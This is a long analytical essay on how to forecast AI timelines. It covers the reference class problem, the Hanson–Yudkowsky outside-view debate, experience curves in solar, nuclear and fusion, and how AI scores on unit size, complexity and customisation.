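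People can disagree even about which technologies nobody forecast. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, a reader called the failure to predict home computers and the web a serious embarrassment for futurists. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 short story. A third thought science fiction was so plentiful that some story would fit almost any invention. Citing only the story that came true is cherry-picking, just as citing only five technologies that arrived late is.

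Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* was that the educated elite of any period greatly underestimate what will become possible, and that futurists are much better at judging what is possible but often expect it too soon. He based this on reading many old predictions, not on a systematic count. If he is right, a technology can arrive later than its enthusiasts forecast but earlier than everyone else expected, as solar power did.

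### Is computing an exception?

Forecasts about computing have done better than most. Albright's panel judged that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent of their forecasts in every other field. Three of Kahn and Wiener's four best-rated predictions were the widespread use of computers in business, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to homes.

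Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare scored 87 percent on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65 percent. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if half-correct forecasts count as successes, or about once in 29 times if they don't. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why. The type of technology was not among the factors with a statistically significant effect.

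Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 were about computing, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and computer chips made from carbon nanotubes, which suggests that the subject alone does not make forecasting easier. Albright suggested that the 1967 forecasts succeeded because computers and communications equipment had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and forecasters could extend those trends. Such trends are much less useful for predicting a particular new product or what people will want to use.

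AI runs on computers, but that doesn't settle which group it belongs to. The military study classed weapons that depend on automatic recognition, including a gun that finds its own target and fires automatically, as physical technologies. By Albright's explanation, there is a good case for applying the exception to AI forecasts that extend a long, steady record, such as the falling cost of computation. The case is weaker for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which no such record measures directly.

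The exception for computing also gives only limited support to short timelines. The studies found that computing forecasts came true by their dates more often than other forecasts, which is a reason to expect fewer delays. But they did not find that computing technologies usually arrived earlier than forecast.

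## Can a reference class be chosen on principle?

Philosophers have not found a rule that picks out one correct reference class for a single event. Forecasters can still test a criterion for sorting technologies, as long as they test it on many at once.

About 45 percent of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967 would arrive by 2000 did so, but for computers and communications the share was about 80 percent. A forecast about AI is both a technology forecast and a computing forecast. It also belongs to many other classes, such as forecasts by people who are raising money. Each class may have a different success rate, and nothing about AI determines which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

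### One man, two averages

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn explained the problem with an imaginary man called John Smith. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures can be true and apply to him, but they lead to opposite advice.

Venn thought that most people would go by the tuberculosis figure, because a man's lungs probably affect his health more than his birthplace does. That is a belief about causes, and it doesn't come from either figure. The better solution was to collect figures for English people with tuberculosis. Forecasters can't do the equivalent for AI, because no earlier technology has matched people at most cognitive work.

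Many philosophers hold that no conclusion is possible when two reference classes conflict and nobody has data on their overlap. But Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that people can often still draw a reasonable one. A puzzle in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) happens to support this. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both. His chance of having paid seems to be 1 percent as a member of the crowd, 67 percent as a Canadian and 90 percent as a Scout. In fact he must have paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians add up to ten payers only if one person is counted twice, and only Alfred belongs to both groups.

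These particular numbers settle the case, although Roth and Tolbert present it as one that the evidence can't settle. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. This inference works because somebody counted everyone at the rodeo. Nobody has a complete list of technologies, so the overlaps between AI's reference classes don't give an answer in the same way.

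### Close cases or many cases

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971) points out in *Statistical Explanation* that narrowness and reliability conflict. The cases in a narrower class are more like the new one, but there are fewer of them, so the statistics are less reliable. Reichenbach knew this and thought that the choice often had to depend on practical needs.

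The frequency of an outcome in a random sample of *n* cases typically differs from its true frequency *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. If the true frequency is 50 percent, the standard error is about 22 percentage points for five cases and 5 points for a hundred. But the hundred cases are less alike than the five, so even a precise estimate of their frequency may be wrong for the new case.

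Suppose that the right frequency for the new case is 50 percent. The table combines the two kinds of error.

| Cases | True frequency in their class | Typical error for the new case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 close ones | 50 percent | 22 points |
| 100 looser ones | 50 percent | 5 points |
| 100 looser ones | 60 percent | 11 points |
| 100 looser ones | 70 percent | 21 points |
| 100 looser ones | 80 percent | 30 points |

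The hundred looser cases are a better guide than five close ones unless their frequency is off by more than about 22 points. Anyone who prefers five close precedents for AI to a large mixed set needs a reason to think the mixed set is further off than that. The graded forecasts give conflicting evidence. In the 1967 set, computing forecasts did about 35 points better than the whole list, so five of them would have been a better guide to computing than the full list. In the military set, forecasts about sensors, communications and similar systems did only 11 points better, so five of them would have been a worse guide than the full list.

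The calculation also assumes that the five cases are a random sample, but nobody chose the lists in the AI debate at random. A forecaster can't keep narrowing the class until the cases match AI exactly, because AGI has never arrived before and the class would be empty.

### Salmon's homogeneous class

Salmon wanted the broadest "homogeneous" class, meaning one that no further feature would split into groups with different rates of the outcome. Someone estimating whether a man will be alive in ten years should take account of his age, his job and whether he has lung cancer, because survival rates differ with each. His eye colour and number plate make no difference to survival, so splitting the class by them only leaves fewer cases in each group.

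A reference class that isn't homogeneous can mislead badly. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club, where a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she may have been relying on a real frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and taking that into account should have completely changed her estimate.

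Salmon's definition also requires that people can tell which cases belong to a class without knowing the outcome, so "every draw of a red ball" is not a permissible class for estimating the chance of drawing red. Fusion-style and solar-style technologies fail this requirement, because people sort them by whether they came late or early. Fusion-style technologies are all late by definition, so their lateness is not evidence that AI will be late. The two groups could become reference classes only if somebody found a feature that separated them and was visible in advance.

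Even then, nobody could confirm that a class was homogeneous. Salmon accepted that people often suspect a class is mixed without knowing what would split it. Doctors might believe, for instance, that something determines which infections respond to penicillin, but not know what it is. Roth and Tolbert add that the condition covers every possible way to divide a class, which gives little guidance to someone with finite data. Five yes-or-no features are enough to divide a hundred technologies into 32 groups, with about three in each.

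Salmon's rule can also give two answers for the same event. He imagines an endless series of draws from an urn, in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws produce a red ball. Both classes could be perfectly homogeneous, and the second draw belongs to both, so its chance of being red could be put at either one quarter or three quarters. Because two is the only even prime, the overlap contains just that one draw, which is too few to provide a frequency that would settle the matter.

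### Does a personal probability avoid the problem?

Most AI timelines are personal judgements, so it might seem that the problem only affects people who count frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every informative account of probability:

- If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, someone has to decide how to divide up the cases.
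- If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, someone has to decide which evidence to include.
- If it is a physical tendency, like that of a coin in a tossing machine, someone has to decide which details of the set-up to include.
- If it is a degree of belief, and the belief has to fit known frequencies, someone has to choose among the frequencies.

A person can avoid the problem of choosing a reference class by allowing any set of probabilities that don't contradict one another. Hájek objects that this leaves it unclear why anyone should act on such probabilities.

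Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is relative to a description. On this view, AGI by 2040 has one probability given that AI is a computing technology and another given that it is a heavily funded one, but no probability independent of any description. He concedes that people still have to work out which probability to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain people's beliefs. So a forecaster who gives AGI a 30 percent chance by some date can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal opinion.

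### The 2005 exchange

In October 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the extropy-chat mailing list about which reference classes are valid. Hanson (2005) started the discussion in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* by asking whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

Yudkowsky replied that no past situations were similar enough to AI to support an outside view, which requires cases that are close to independent draws from the same process. He argued that analogies did not qualify, and that people tended to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed".

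Hanson thought this was much too strict, and proposed a class that would include AI: all predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike any existing event. Researchers could collect these predictions, count how many came true, and record how long they took. They could then run a multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each of several features is associated with the outcome when the others stay the same.

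In his next message (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005), Yudkowsky argued that if a reference class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. The outside view had worked for Kahneman's curriculum team because the right class was obvious. He thought Hanson had chosen his class with a good idea of what the data would show. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of the cases, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what to include, and would probably remember successes or failures depending on what they wanted to prove.

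Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a reference class obvious, arguing that each criterion on a list would give people another opportunity for motivated reasoning. For example, if a list has five criteria and each has two defensible readings, a determined person can choose among 32 versions of the class. He would accept an outside view only when someone could learn from a statistical paper or an expert what had happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing.

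Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such limit and had warned against making too many excuses for not using the outside view. He argued that a statistician can analyse any set of cases with any set of features, though he agreed that leaving out cases or features because of their effect on the answer could bias the result. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

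Yudkowsky's criticism of the proposed class seems right, since Hanson built it around the claim he wanted to test. But leaving the criteria unstated doesn't remove the bias, because people can bend an unwritten idea of what is obvious at least as easily as a written rule. Hanson's proposal has since had a partial test, when Fye and colleagues tried and failed to model which forecasts would succeed. Their failure suggests that a regression on easily recorded features is not enough, though it doesn't show that no successful model exists.

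### Balls from the same barrel

By 2010 Yudkowsky was willing to state a test, which is that the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he imagines someone with records of more than 150 homework predictions, which show that students usually finish about a day before the deadline. A new student plans to finish eight days early and insists that this time will be different. This case passes the test because the same sort of pressures act on every student, and the forecaster chose the past cases in the same way as the new one. Predicting when the new student will finish is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn.

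The test excludes fewer classes than it seems to, because a sufficiently mixed class passes easily. Solar panels, genome sequencing and vaccines have so little in common that AI may be no more different from them than they are from each other. However, such a mixed class supports only a vague forecast. The test also depends on how people measure difference, which the two sides of the timelines debate disagree about. A self-driving car is closer to a chatbot than to a fusion reactor if what matters is learning from data, but it may be closer to the reactor if what matters is how serious a failure would be.

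A more useful condition is that people choose the past cases and the new one in the same way. Both lists in the timelines debate fail it, because people chose fusion and solar power for their outcomes and can't have chosen AI for its outcome, which is still unknown.

Commenters on the 2010 post disagreed about what was obvious when they argued over whether aliens would be dangerous. One thought the obvious reference class was previous examples of contact. Another asked why the obvious method wasn't to extend a trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens.

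Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's causal reasoning relied on poorly grounded ideas, and suggested that people openly compare the concepts they use. They should say what detail each concept leaves out, explain why the omission is reasonable in this case, and check how well the concept has worked for others. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes a similar rule of Hanson's for new concepts about distant matters: "insist they first show their value nearby". Yudkowsky suggested listing the events behind each comparison without their labels. He thought the invention of agriculture would then seem to be very weak evidence about AI.

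Yudkowsky wanted a causal reason to think one case resembles another, while Hanson wanted evidence that such reasons have worked before. A criterion for choosing AI's reference class could meet both demands.

### What a criterion would need

Evidence can be much more useful when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert give the example of two models that predict whether patients will have to return to hospital. The two models can't both be right, on average, about the patients to whom the first gives a clearly higher probability than the second. If the first predicts that 50 percent of these patients will return, the second predicts 30 percent, and 45 percent do, then the second model is 15 points too low and its makers can correct it.

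Each correction reduces a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models rarely disagree by much. For two fairly good models, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring their predictions within 5 points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

People arguing about AI could borrow this method by turning each list into a rule that gives a probability of lateness for any technology. Researchers would then check the technologies on which the two rules disagreed. There are far fewer than 34,000 suitable technologies. But if the rules only had to agree within 20 points on 80 percent of technologies, the same formula gives a few hundred cases, about the size of the larger graded sets. That figure is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. Even a successful rule would give only a frequency for technologies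 with AI's features, and Roth and Tolbert say their method can't settle the probability of a single event.

A rule of this kind needs a feature that separates early technologies from late ones, and there should be a reason to expect that feature to affect timing. Venn had a reason to give more weight to Smith's lungs than to his birthplace. Sanders gave a reason of this sort for self-driving cars when he argued that learning is slow wherever each trial is expensive. Without such a reason, coincidences are too easy to find. Suppose there are three late technologies and three early ones, and each has a 50 percent chance of possessing some meaningless feature. The feature will separate the two groups perfectly one time in 32. Someone who tries 22 independent features of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one that does so.

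Even with a plausible reason behind it, a criterion also has to work on technologies that nobody used to find it, because people can invent a reason for almost any pattern after seeing it. On ten new cases, split evenly between early and late, a feature unrelated to the outcome would get nine or more right only about 1 percent of the time. Hanson similarly demands that an idea be shown to work on nearby cases. This test also limits the harm from the motivated choices that worried Yudkowsky, because someone can adjust a criterion until it fits fusion and solar power, but the adjustments are unlikely to help with technologies they have never looked at.

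Finally, researchers need to write down, before they know the answers, which milestone counts, whose forecast they will compare it with, and how long a delay counts as late. Otherwise a researcher could put COVID-19 vaccines in either group by choosing afterwards between emergency use and full approval as the milestone.

The same applies to the features. Scorers should use only what people knew when they made the forecast, and ideally shouldn't know which technologies arrived early. That is hard to arrange for famous examples, because anyone who now scores solar power as it stood in 1995 knows that panels became cheap. Less familiar technologies would make a fairer test. For AI, the scorers should apply the same written rules without being told which scores point to an early arrival.

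## Which features go with fast improvement?

The best candidates come from research on energy technology costs. Products tend to get cheaper faster if they are small, simple in design and the same for every customer. Solar panels have all three features, and nuclear power stations have none. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this pattern to forecast how quickly fusion power would get cheaper (*Nature Energy*, 2026). But the research covers technologies that already work and measures how fast their costs fall, not whether they arrive early or late.

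### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what it cost to build aircraft. The rule named after him is:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units ever made, and *b* measures how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. The percentage drop, 1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, is called the experience rate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20 percent as a typical value. At that rate, the 200th unit costs 80 percent as much as the 100th.

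Halving the cost takes 1/*b* doublings. The table uses the range that Tang and colleagues predict for fusion and the comparison rates for other products that Tang gave to MIT Technology Review.

| Experience rate | Example | Doublings to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Fusion, low estimate | 34 | 21 billion-fold |
| 8 percent | Fusion, high estimate | 8.3 | 320-fold |
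| 12 percent | Onshore wind | 5.4 | 43-fold |
| 20 percent | Lithium-ion batteries | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| 23 percent | Solar modules | 2.7 | 6-fold |

The cost would effectively never halve at 2 percent. It could halve at 8 percent, but only after the industry had built hundreds of times as many plants as it started with.

An experience rate is the fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles, so the yearly fall depends on how fast output grows. With a rate of 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent a year if cumulative output doubles every year, but by only about 2 percent a year if it takes a decade to double. Solar panels were already small and standardised in 1978, when Congress set its cost goal for 1988, but they missed it by more than 20 years. Sales stayed low until governments such as Germany's began to subsidise solar power. So even a technology with all the features that go with fast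 improvement can run decades late if few people buy it.

### Why complexity slows improvement

McNerney and colleagues explain Wright's law with a simple model of trial and error. A product has many components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks one at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the affected components now cost less in total.

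Suppose no component affects any other, and the cost of a new version is equally likely to be anywhere in a fixed range. The chance that a new version is cheaper is then proportional to the current cost. Once the cost has halved, the next improvement takes twice as many attempts. This is enough to produce Wright's law, with an experience rate of 50 percent.

Now suppose that each change affects four components. All four new costs have to come out low together, so halving the cost divides the chance of the next improvement by 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. In general the model gives

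*b* = 1/(*γd*)

where *d* is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the inventor picked, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Halving the cost takes 1/*b* doublings, which is simply *γ* times *d*. If *γ* is 1 and each change affects three components, the cost halves after three doublings, for an experience rate of about 21 percent. If each change affects 34 components, it takes 34 doublings, as in the lowest estimate for fusion.

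In this model, the total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a huge machine could improve as fast as a small one if its parts were equally independent. When some parts are more interconnected than others, the slowest to improve eventually make up most of the cost and determine how fast the whole product improves. If there are only one or two of these bottlenecks, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

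The model is a reason to expect complexity to matter, but it isn't evidence that it does. McNerney and colleagues describe how to test the model using the charts that engineers already draw to show which parts of a design affect which others, but they did not run the test, and they note that *γ* is hard to measure separately. They also assume that inventors search at random and never rearrange the design, although real engineers learn from earlier attempts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology. This omission matters for genome sequencing, where the biggest fall in cost came from a new method of reading DNA, not from better parts for the old machines.

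### Size and customisation

Two studies published in 2020 looked at real technologies. In *Joule*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt sorted low-carbon technologies by how complex their designs are and how much suppliers must adapt each one to its site or user. Solar modules are simple and standardised, while nuclear power stations are complex and largely built to order. Malhotra and Schmidt argued that experience rates fall as complexity and customisation rise. A factory that finds a cheaper way to make a standard panel can use it on every later panel, but a builder who solves a problem at one station may not meet the same problem at the next.

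In *Science*, Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies by the size of a single unit. Smaller ones tended to spread faster and have higher experience rates, and they were less risky to invest in. Small units have an advantage partly because it takes many more of them to reach the same total capacity. A thousand gigawatts takes 1,000 power stations of one gigawatt each, which is ten doublings from the first station, or 2.5 billion solar panels of 400 watts each, which is about 31 doublings from the first panel. If both had an experience rate of 10 percent, the last power station would cost 65 percent less than the first, and the last panel would cost 96 percent less.

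It is hard to tell which of these features cause fast improvement because they overlap. Large machines are usually also complex and built to order, and only a few dozen energy technologies have good cost records. Size is irrelevant in McNerney's model except as a sign of complexity, but in the arithmetic above it matters even if complexity doesn't.

Flyvbjerg's data on construction projects bear more directly on whether a technology arrives early or late, because they compare results with forecasts. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner list average cost overruns by project type, from a collection of more than 16,000 projects. Solar projects went over budget by 1 percent on average and wind projects by 13 percent. The average was 120 percent for nuclear power stations, 157 percent for the Olympic Games and 238 percent for nuclear waste storage. Flyvbjerg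 attributes the difference to modularity. Builders of a solar farm repeat one small step thousands of times, so they get good at it and can predict what the next one will cost.

Other entries on the list fit this explanation less well. Fossil fuel power stations are also large and complicated, but they went over budget by only 16 percent. Information technology projects went over by an average of 73 percent, almost as much as large hydroelectric dams, although software is easy to divide into modules and costs almost nothing to copy. Many of those projects involved customising a system for one organisation, which could explain the overruns, but it is easy to find such an explanation after seeing the figure.

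An overrun also measures the error in a project's budget, not in long-range forecasts. The 1 percent figure means that people about to build a solar farm knew what it would cost. Over the same years, long-range forecasters badly underestimated how fast solar prices would fall. Long-range forecasts for nuclear power were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that for several decades American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

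Forecasters therefore seem to have expected too little of solar power, a small, simple technology, and too much of nuclear power, a large, complex one. If this pattern is general, the features could be used to predict which way a forecast will be wrong as well as how fast a technology will improve. But these are the two best-known cases in the field, and people developed the idea with both in mind.

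### An estimate for fusion

Tang and colleagues, including Schmidt, applied the idea to fusion, whose outcome is still unknown. They asked fusion experts to assess the unit size, complexity and need for customisation of the two leading designs, one using magnets to confine the fuel and the other lasers. Tang told MIT Technology Review that there was "almost unanimous agreement that fusion is incredibly complex". The team concluded that fusion plants would also be very large, with an intermediate need for customisation. They estimated an experience rate of 2 to 8 percent for fusion, based on the rates of existing technologies with similar features. Earlier cost projections for fusion had assumed 8 to 20 percent.

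The IET, a British engineering institution, quotes Tang as calling this the first "evidence-backed range" for fusion. The range rests on more evidence than the rates it replaces, which the study describes as highly arbitrary, but it still looks too narrow. Nuclear fission is probably the existing technology most like fusion in size and complexity. Its experience rate has varied from 2 to 15 percent depending on the country and the type of reactor, according to *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026). Some studies have found negative rates, meaning that each doubling made reactors more expensive.

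Böhnlein and colleagues collected 56 cost studies of fusion, published between 1975 and 2024, and calculated the experience rates that the estimates imply. For magnetic designs, the estimates average $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, doublings, so the implied rate is 1 − (6,086/12,592)<sup>1/3.3</sup>, or about 20 percent. Their full simulation, which draws costs at random from the range of published estimates, gives 19.5 percent.

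With an experience rate of 8 percent, the tenth plant would cost about $9,500 per kilowatt instead of $6,086. The industry would need to build about 420 plants to reach $6,086 at that rate, and nearly 70 billion at a rate of 2 percent.

The simulation's average rate for laser designs and others that compress the fuel was 30 percent, higher than the rate for solar modules. The abstract gives "more than 30%" for fusion as a whole, but the detailed results don't support this. The studies gave no cost for a first plant of the type that compresses the fuel, so Böhnlein and colleagues assumed it would cost 30 percent more than a magnetic one. Without that guess, the same figures imply a rate of about 24 percent. Böhnlein and colleagues consider the implied rates too optimistic, and infeasible compared with fission's record.

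Fusion companies reject the ETH study. According to C3's *Zap Energy*, Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, complained that the ETH researchers never spoke to any industry leaders. But MIT Technology Review reported that the interviewees included people who work at fusion companies. Neither point shows the estimate is wrong, since people raising money for fusion have a reason to expect costs to fall quickly.

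A more substantial objection is that the estimate covers only two designs, both large and complex. Anthony Pancotti, a co-founder of Helion, is sure that fusion can be affordable, and Helion's machine works in pulses without needing ignition. Tang and colleagues want researchers to look for designs whose costs could fall faster, and their method would give a small, simple fusion machine a higher rate.

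As argued in the previous section, a criterion has to work on technologies other than those used to find it. Fusion is one such technology, but nobody can check the forecast yet, because measuring fusion's experience rate would take several working plants and there are none.

### How far ahead cost trends can be trusted

If features can only suggest a range, a forecaster might do better to extend a technology's own record. Farmer and Lafond tested this on products ranging from transistors to beer. They put themselves at past dates, used only the data available by then, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The squared error of such a forecast, measured on the logarithm of cost, should average

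*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a year's random change, *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the record and *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The *τ* term comes from random changes that add up over time. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from measuring the past trend imperfectly, an error that gets worse the further the forecaster extends the line.

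Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. On average, *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, also measured on a log scale. If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for 20 years, its expected cost after ten more years is 37 percent of today's, but a typical error would put it between 25 and 54 percent. For a technology whose cost falls by about 39 percent a year, the typical error after ten years is a factor of five in either direction.

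Suppose that, on trend, a technology will reach a certain price in ten years. The typical error in that date is about four years for the slower technology and a little over three for the faster one. The faster technology's price is much less certain, but it also falls more quickly, so a given error in price shifts the date less. Real errors are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. An error of a few years in ten still compares well with the record of expert forecasts.

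However, this result leaves out some of the worst cases. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. Nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped. They were open about this, and it was sensible because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. But a forecaster doesn't know which group a new technology will belong to.

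Their data also measure cost per unit, which misses changes in quality. Televisions got much better as well as cheaper, so the fall in price understates the improvement.

### Does output cause the fall in cost?

Wright's law suggests that making more of something makes it cheaper. But lower prices also lead people to buy more, and both can happen at once. Suppose outside research cuts a product's cost by 10 percent a year, however many units anyone makes, while output grows by 30 percent a year. Plotting cost against cumulative output would show a perfect experience curve with a rate of 24 percent, even though the makers had learned nothing from production. If output had grown by 60 percent a year instead, the same fall in cost would give a rate of 14 percent.

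This may be why production data add so little to forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than a simple trend over time. When one method overestimated a cost, the other usually overestimated it by a similar amount.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer separated the two effects in a 2022 paper by studying American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered aircraft and weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. The researchers attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to improvements that would have come with time anyway. If the same is true elsewhere, governments can speed up a technology's progress by buying it, but by less than its experience curve suggests.

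Small, standard products may have high experience rates because their makers learn more from each unit, or because their makers can easily adopt ideas from other industries. Solar manufacturers, for example, used silicon and equipment that the computer chip industry had already developed. Small size and standardization could help predict improvement in either case, but a forecaster who doesn't know which cause is at work can't be sure the pattern will hold for a new kind of technology.

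### Before the first unit

Wright's law describes how a product's cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, so it can't be applied until somebody has made a working product. It also takes the cost of the first unit as given, and nobody knows that cost for fusion. In *Fusion Fantasy (Nature Energy report)*, Maize (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues found estimates ranging from $1,400 to $43,000 per kilowatt. Even at an experience rate of 20 percent, the industry would have to build about 40,000 plants to bring the cost down from the top of that range to the bottom. Uncertainty about the first plant's cost therefore matters more than the dispute over experience rates.

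Vaccines show most clearly that the features in this research don't capture how hard a product is to develop. A dose of an HIV vaccine would presumably be as small and standardised as a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and factories could make both by the billion, so the two would score about the same. Yet a COVID-19 vaccine arrived in eleven months, while there is still no HIV vaccine, because HIV is much harder to vaccinate against.

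The features might still affect how long a first demonstration takes. McNerney's model is based on attempts at improvement, not units sold, so it could in principle apply to laboratory work. Turchi similarly attributes fusion's delays to experiments that are too large and expensive to repeat quickly. ITER is an extreme example. Its partners have spent well over a decade building a single machine and can't learn from its operation until at least 2034. But a demonstration also has to cross a threshold, and halving the cost of building a product may not bring it any closer to working.

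The military forecasts weakly suggest that this might be worth testing. Forecasts about sensors, communications and similar systems scored higher than those about weapons, armour and vehicles, which tend to be bigger. But Kott and Perconti sorted the forecasts by subject and did not measure size, complexity or customisation. A direct test would take a list made in advance, such as Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, score each item on those three features, and compare the scores with the dates of first demonstration.

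## Does AI have those features?

AI looks more like solar power than fusion on most of these features when the forecast is about existing models. Companies can copy these models at almost no cost, replace them every few months and sell them while working on the next ones. AI does worse on reliability. These features are also much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the research behind them covered only products that already worked.

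### Copies, training runs and data centres

AI's score on unit size depends on what counts as a unit. A copy of a trained model is a small, standard unit, since making another means copying a file. But a company has to train the model first and then run it in a data centre, and developers planned single sites for 2026 that would each draw about a gigawatt.

A gigawatt data centre is still easier to build than a gigawatt nuclear reactor. It contains many thousands of nearly identical chips, so builders repeat the same step, as they do on a solar farm, and can switch on one part before finishing the rest. Training is less modular, because many chips have to work on the same model for weeks or months, and a bad design can waste the whole run. Developers reduce this risk by trying ideas on small models first. Fusion researchers build small machines too, but they need a large one to study a plasma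 that keeps itself hot.

AI developers can also try again much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later (Le Recul, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, 2026). Both had successors by mid-November. Anthropic's successor, Fable 5.2, costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 and produces text up to 30 percent faster (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

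Many releases only add further training to an existing base model, so not every release repeats the most expensive step. Even so, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or about one every four months. If Turchi is right that fusion is slow because its experiments are hard to repeat, AI has a very large advantage.

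Complexity is harder to score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness the results of one much simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. In McNerney's model, a technology improves more slowly when each change affects more of its other parts. Engineers improve a trained network by changing the training method and letting computers work out its billions of numbers again. Those numbers all depend on one another, but this should slow improvement less than it would if engineers had to redesign them one at a time. A survey of AI engineers, like the one Tang and colleagues ran for fusion, would be better evidence than this argument.

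### One model for everyone

The same model can write software, summarise a contract and translate a letter, and customers adapt it mostly by giving it instructions and documents. That is much less customisation than a nuclear power station needs. But making the model useful inside a company can take a lot more work. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, argues that models are becoming like electricity, and that the valuable part will be the workflows, data and customer relationships that companies build around them.

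A test at the research group Epoch AI shows how hard the fitting can be. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving leading models some of the group's regular work, including designing a graphic with many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Fable 5.1's chart was so crowded that readers would have struggled to understand it, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. For more basic charts, however, the same model usually produces something acceptable on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

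Companies that install AI are also running information technology projects, which went 73 percent over budget on average in Flyvbjerg's data. This is a good reason to expect widespread use to take longer than the models' abilities suggest, but little reason to expect a long wait for AGI, because a laboratory could demonstrate AGI without adapting it to another company's operations. An AGI might also learn how a company works on the job, as new employees do.

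### Money and sales

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. That works out to more per week than the total private investment fusion companies reported for 2021 to 2025. A lack of money is the usual excuse for fusion's missed dates, but AI is not short of money at present.

AI companies can also sell products long before they reach AGI. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier. Solar companies could likewise sell panels for satellites and remote equipment decades before solar power could compete with coal. Fusion companies have signed contracts for future electricity but have never delivered any.

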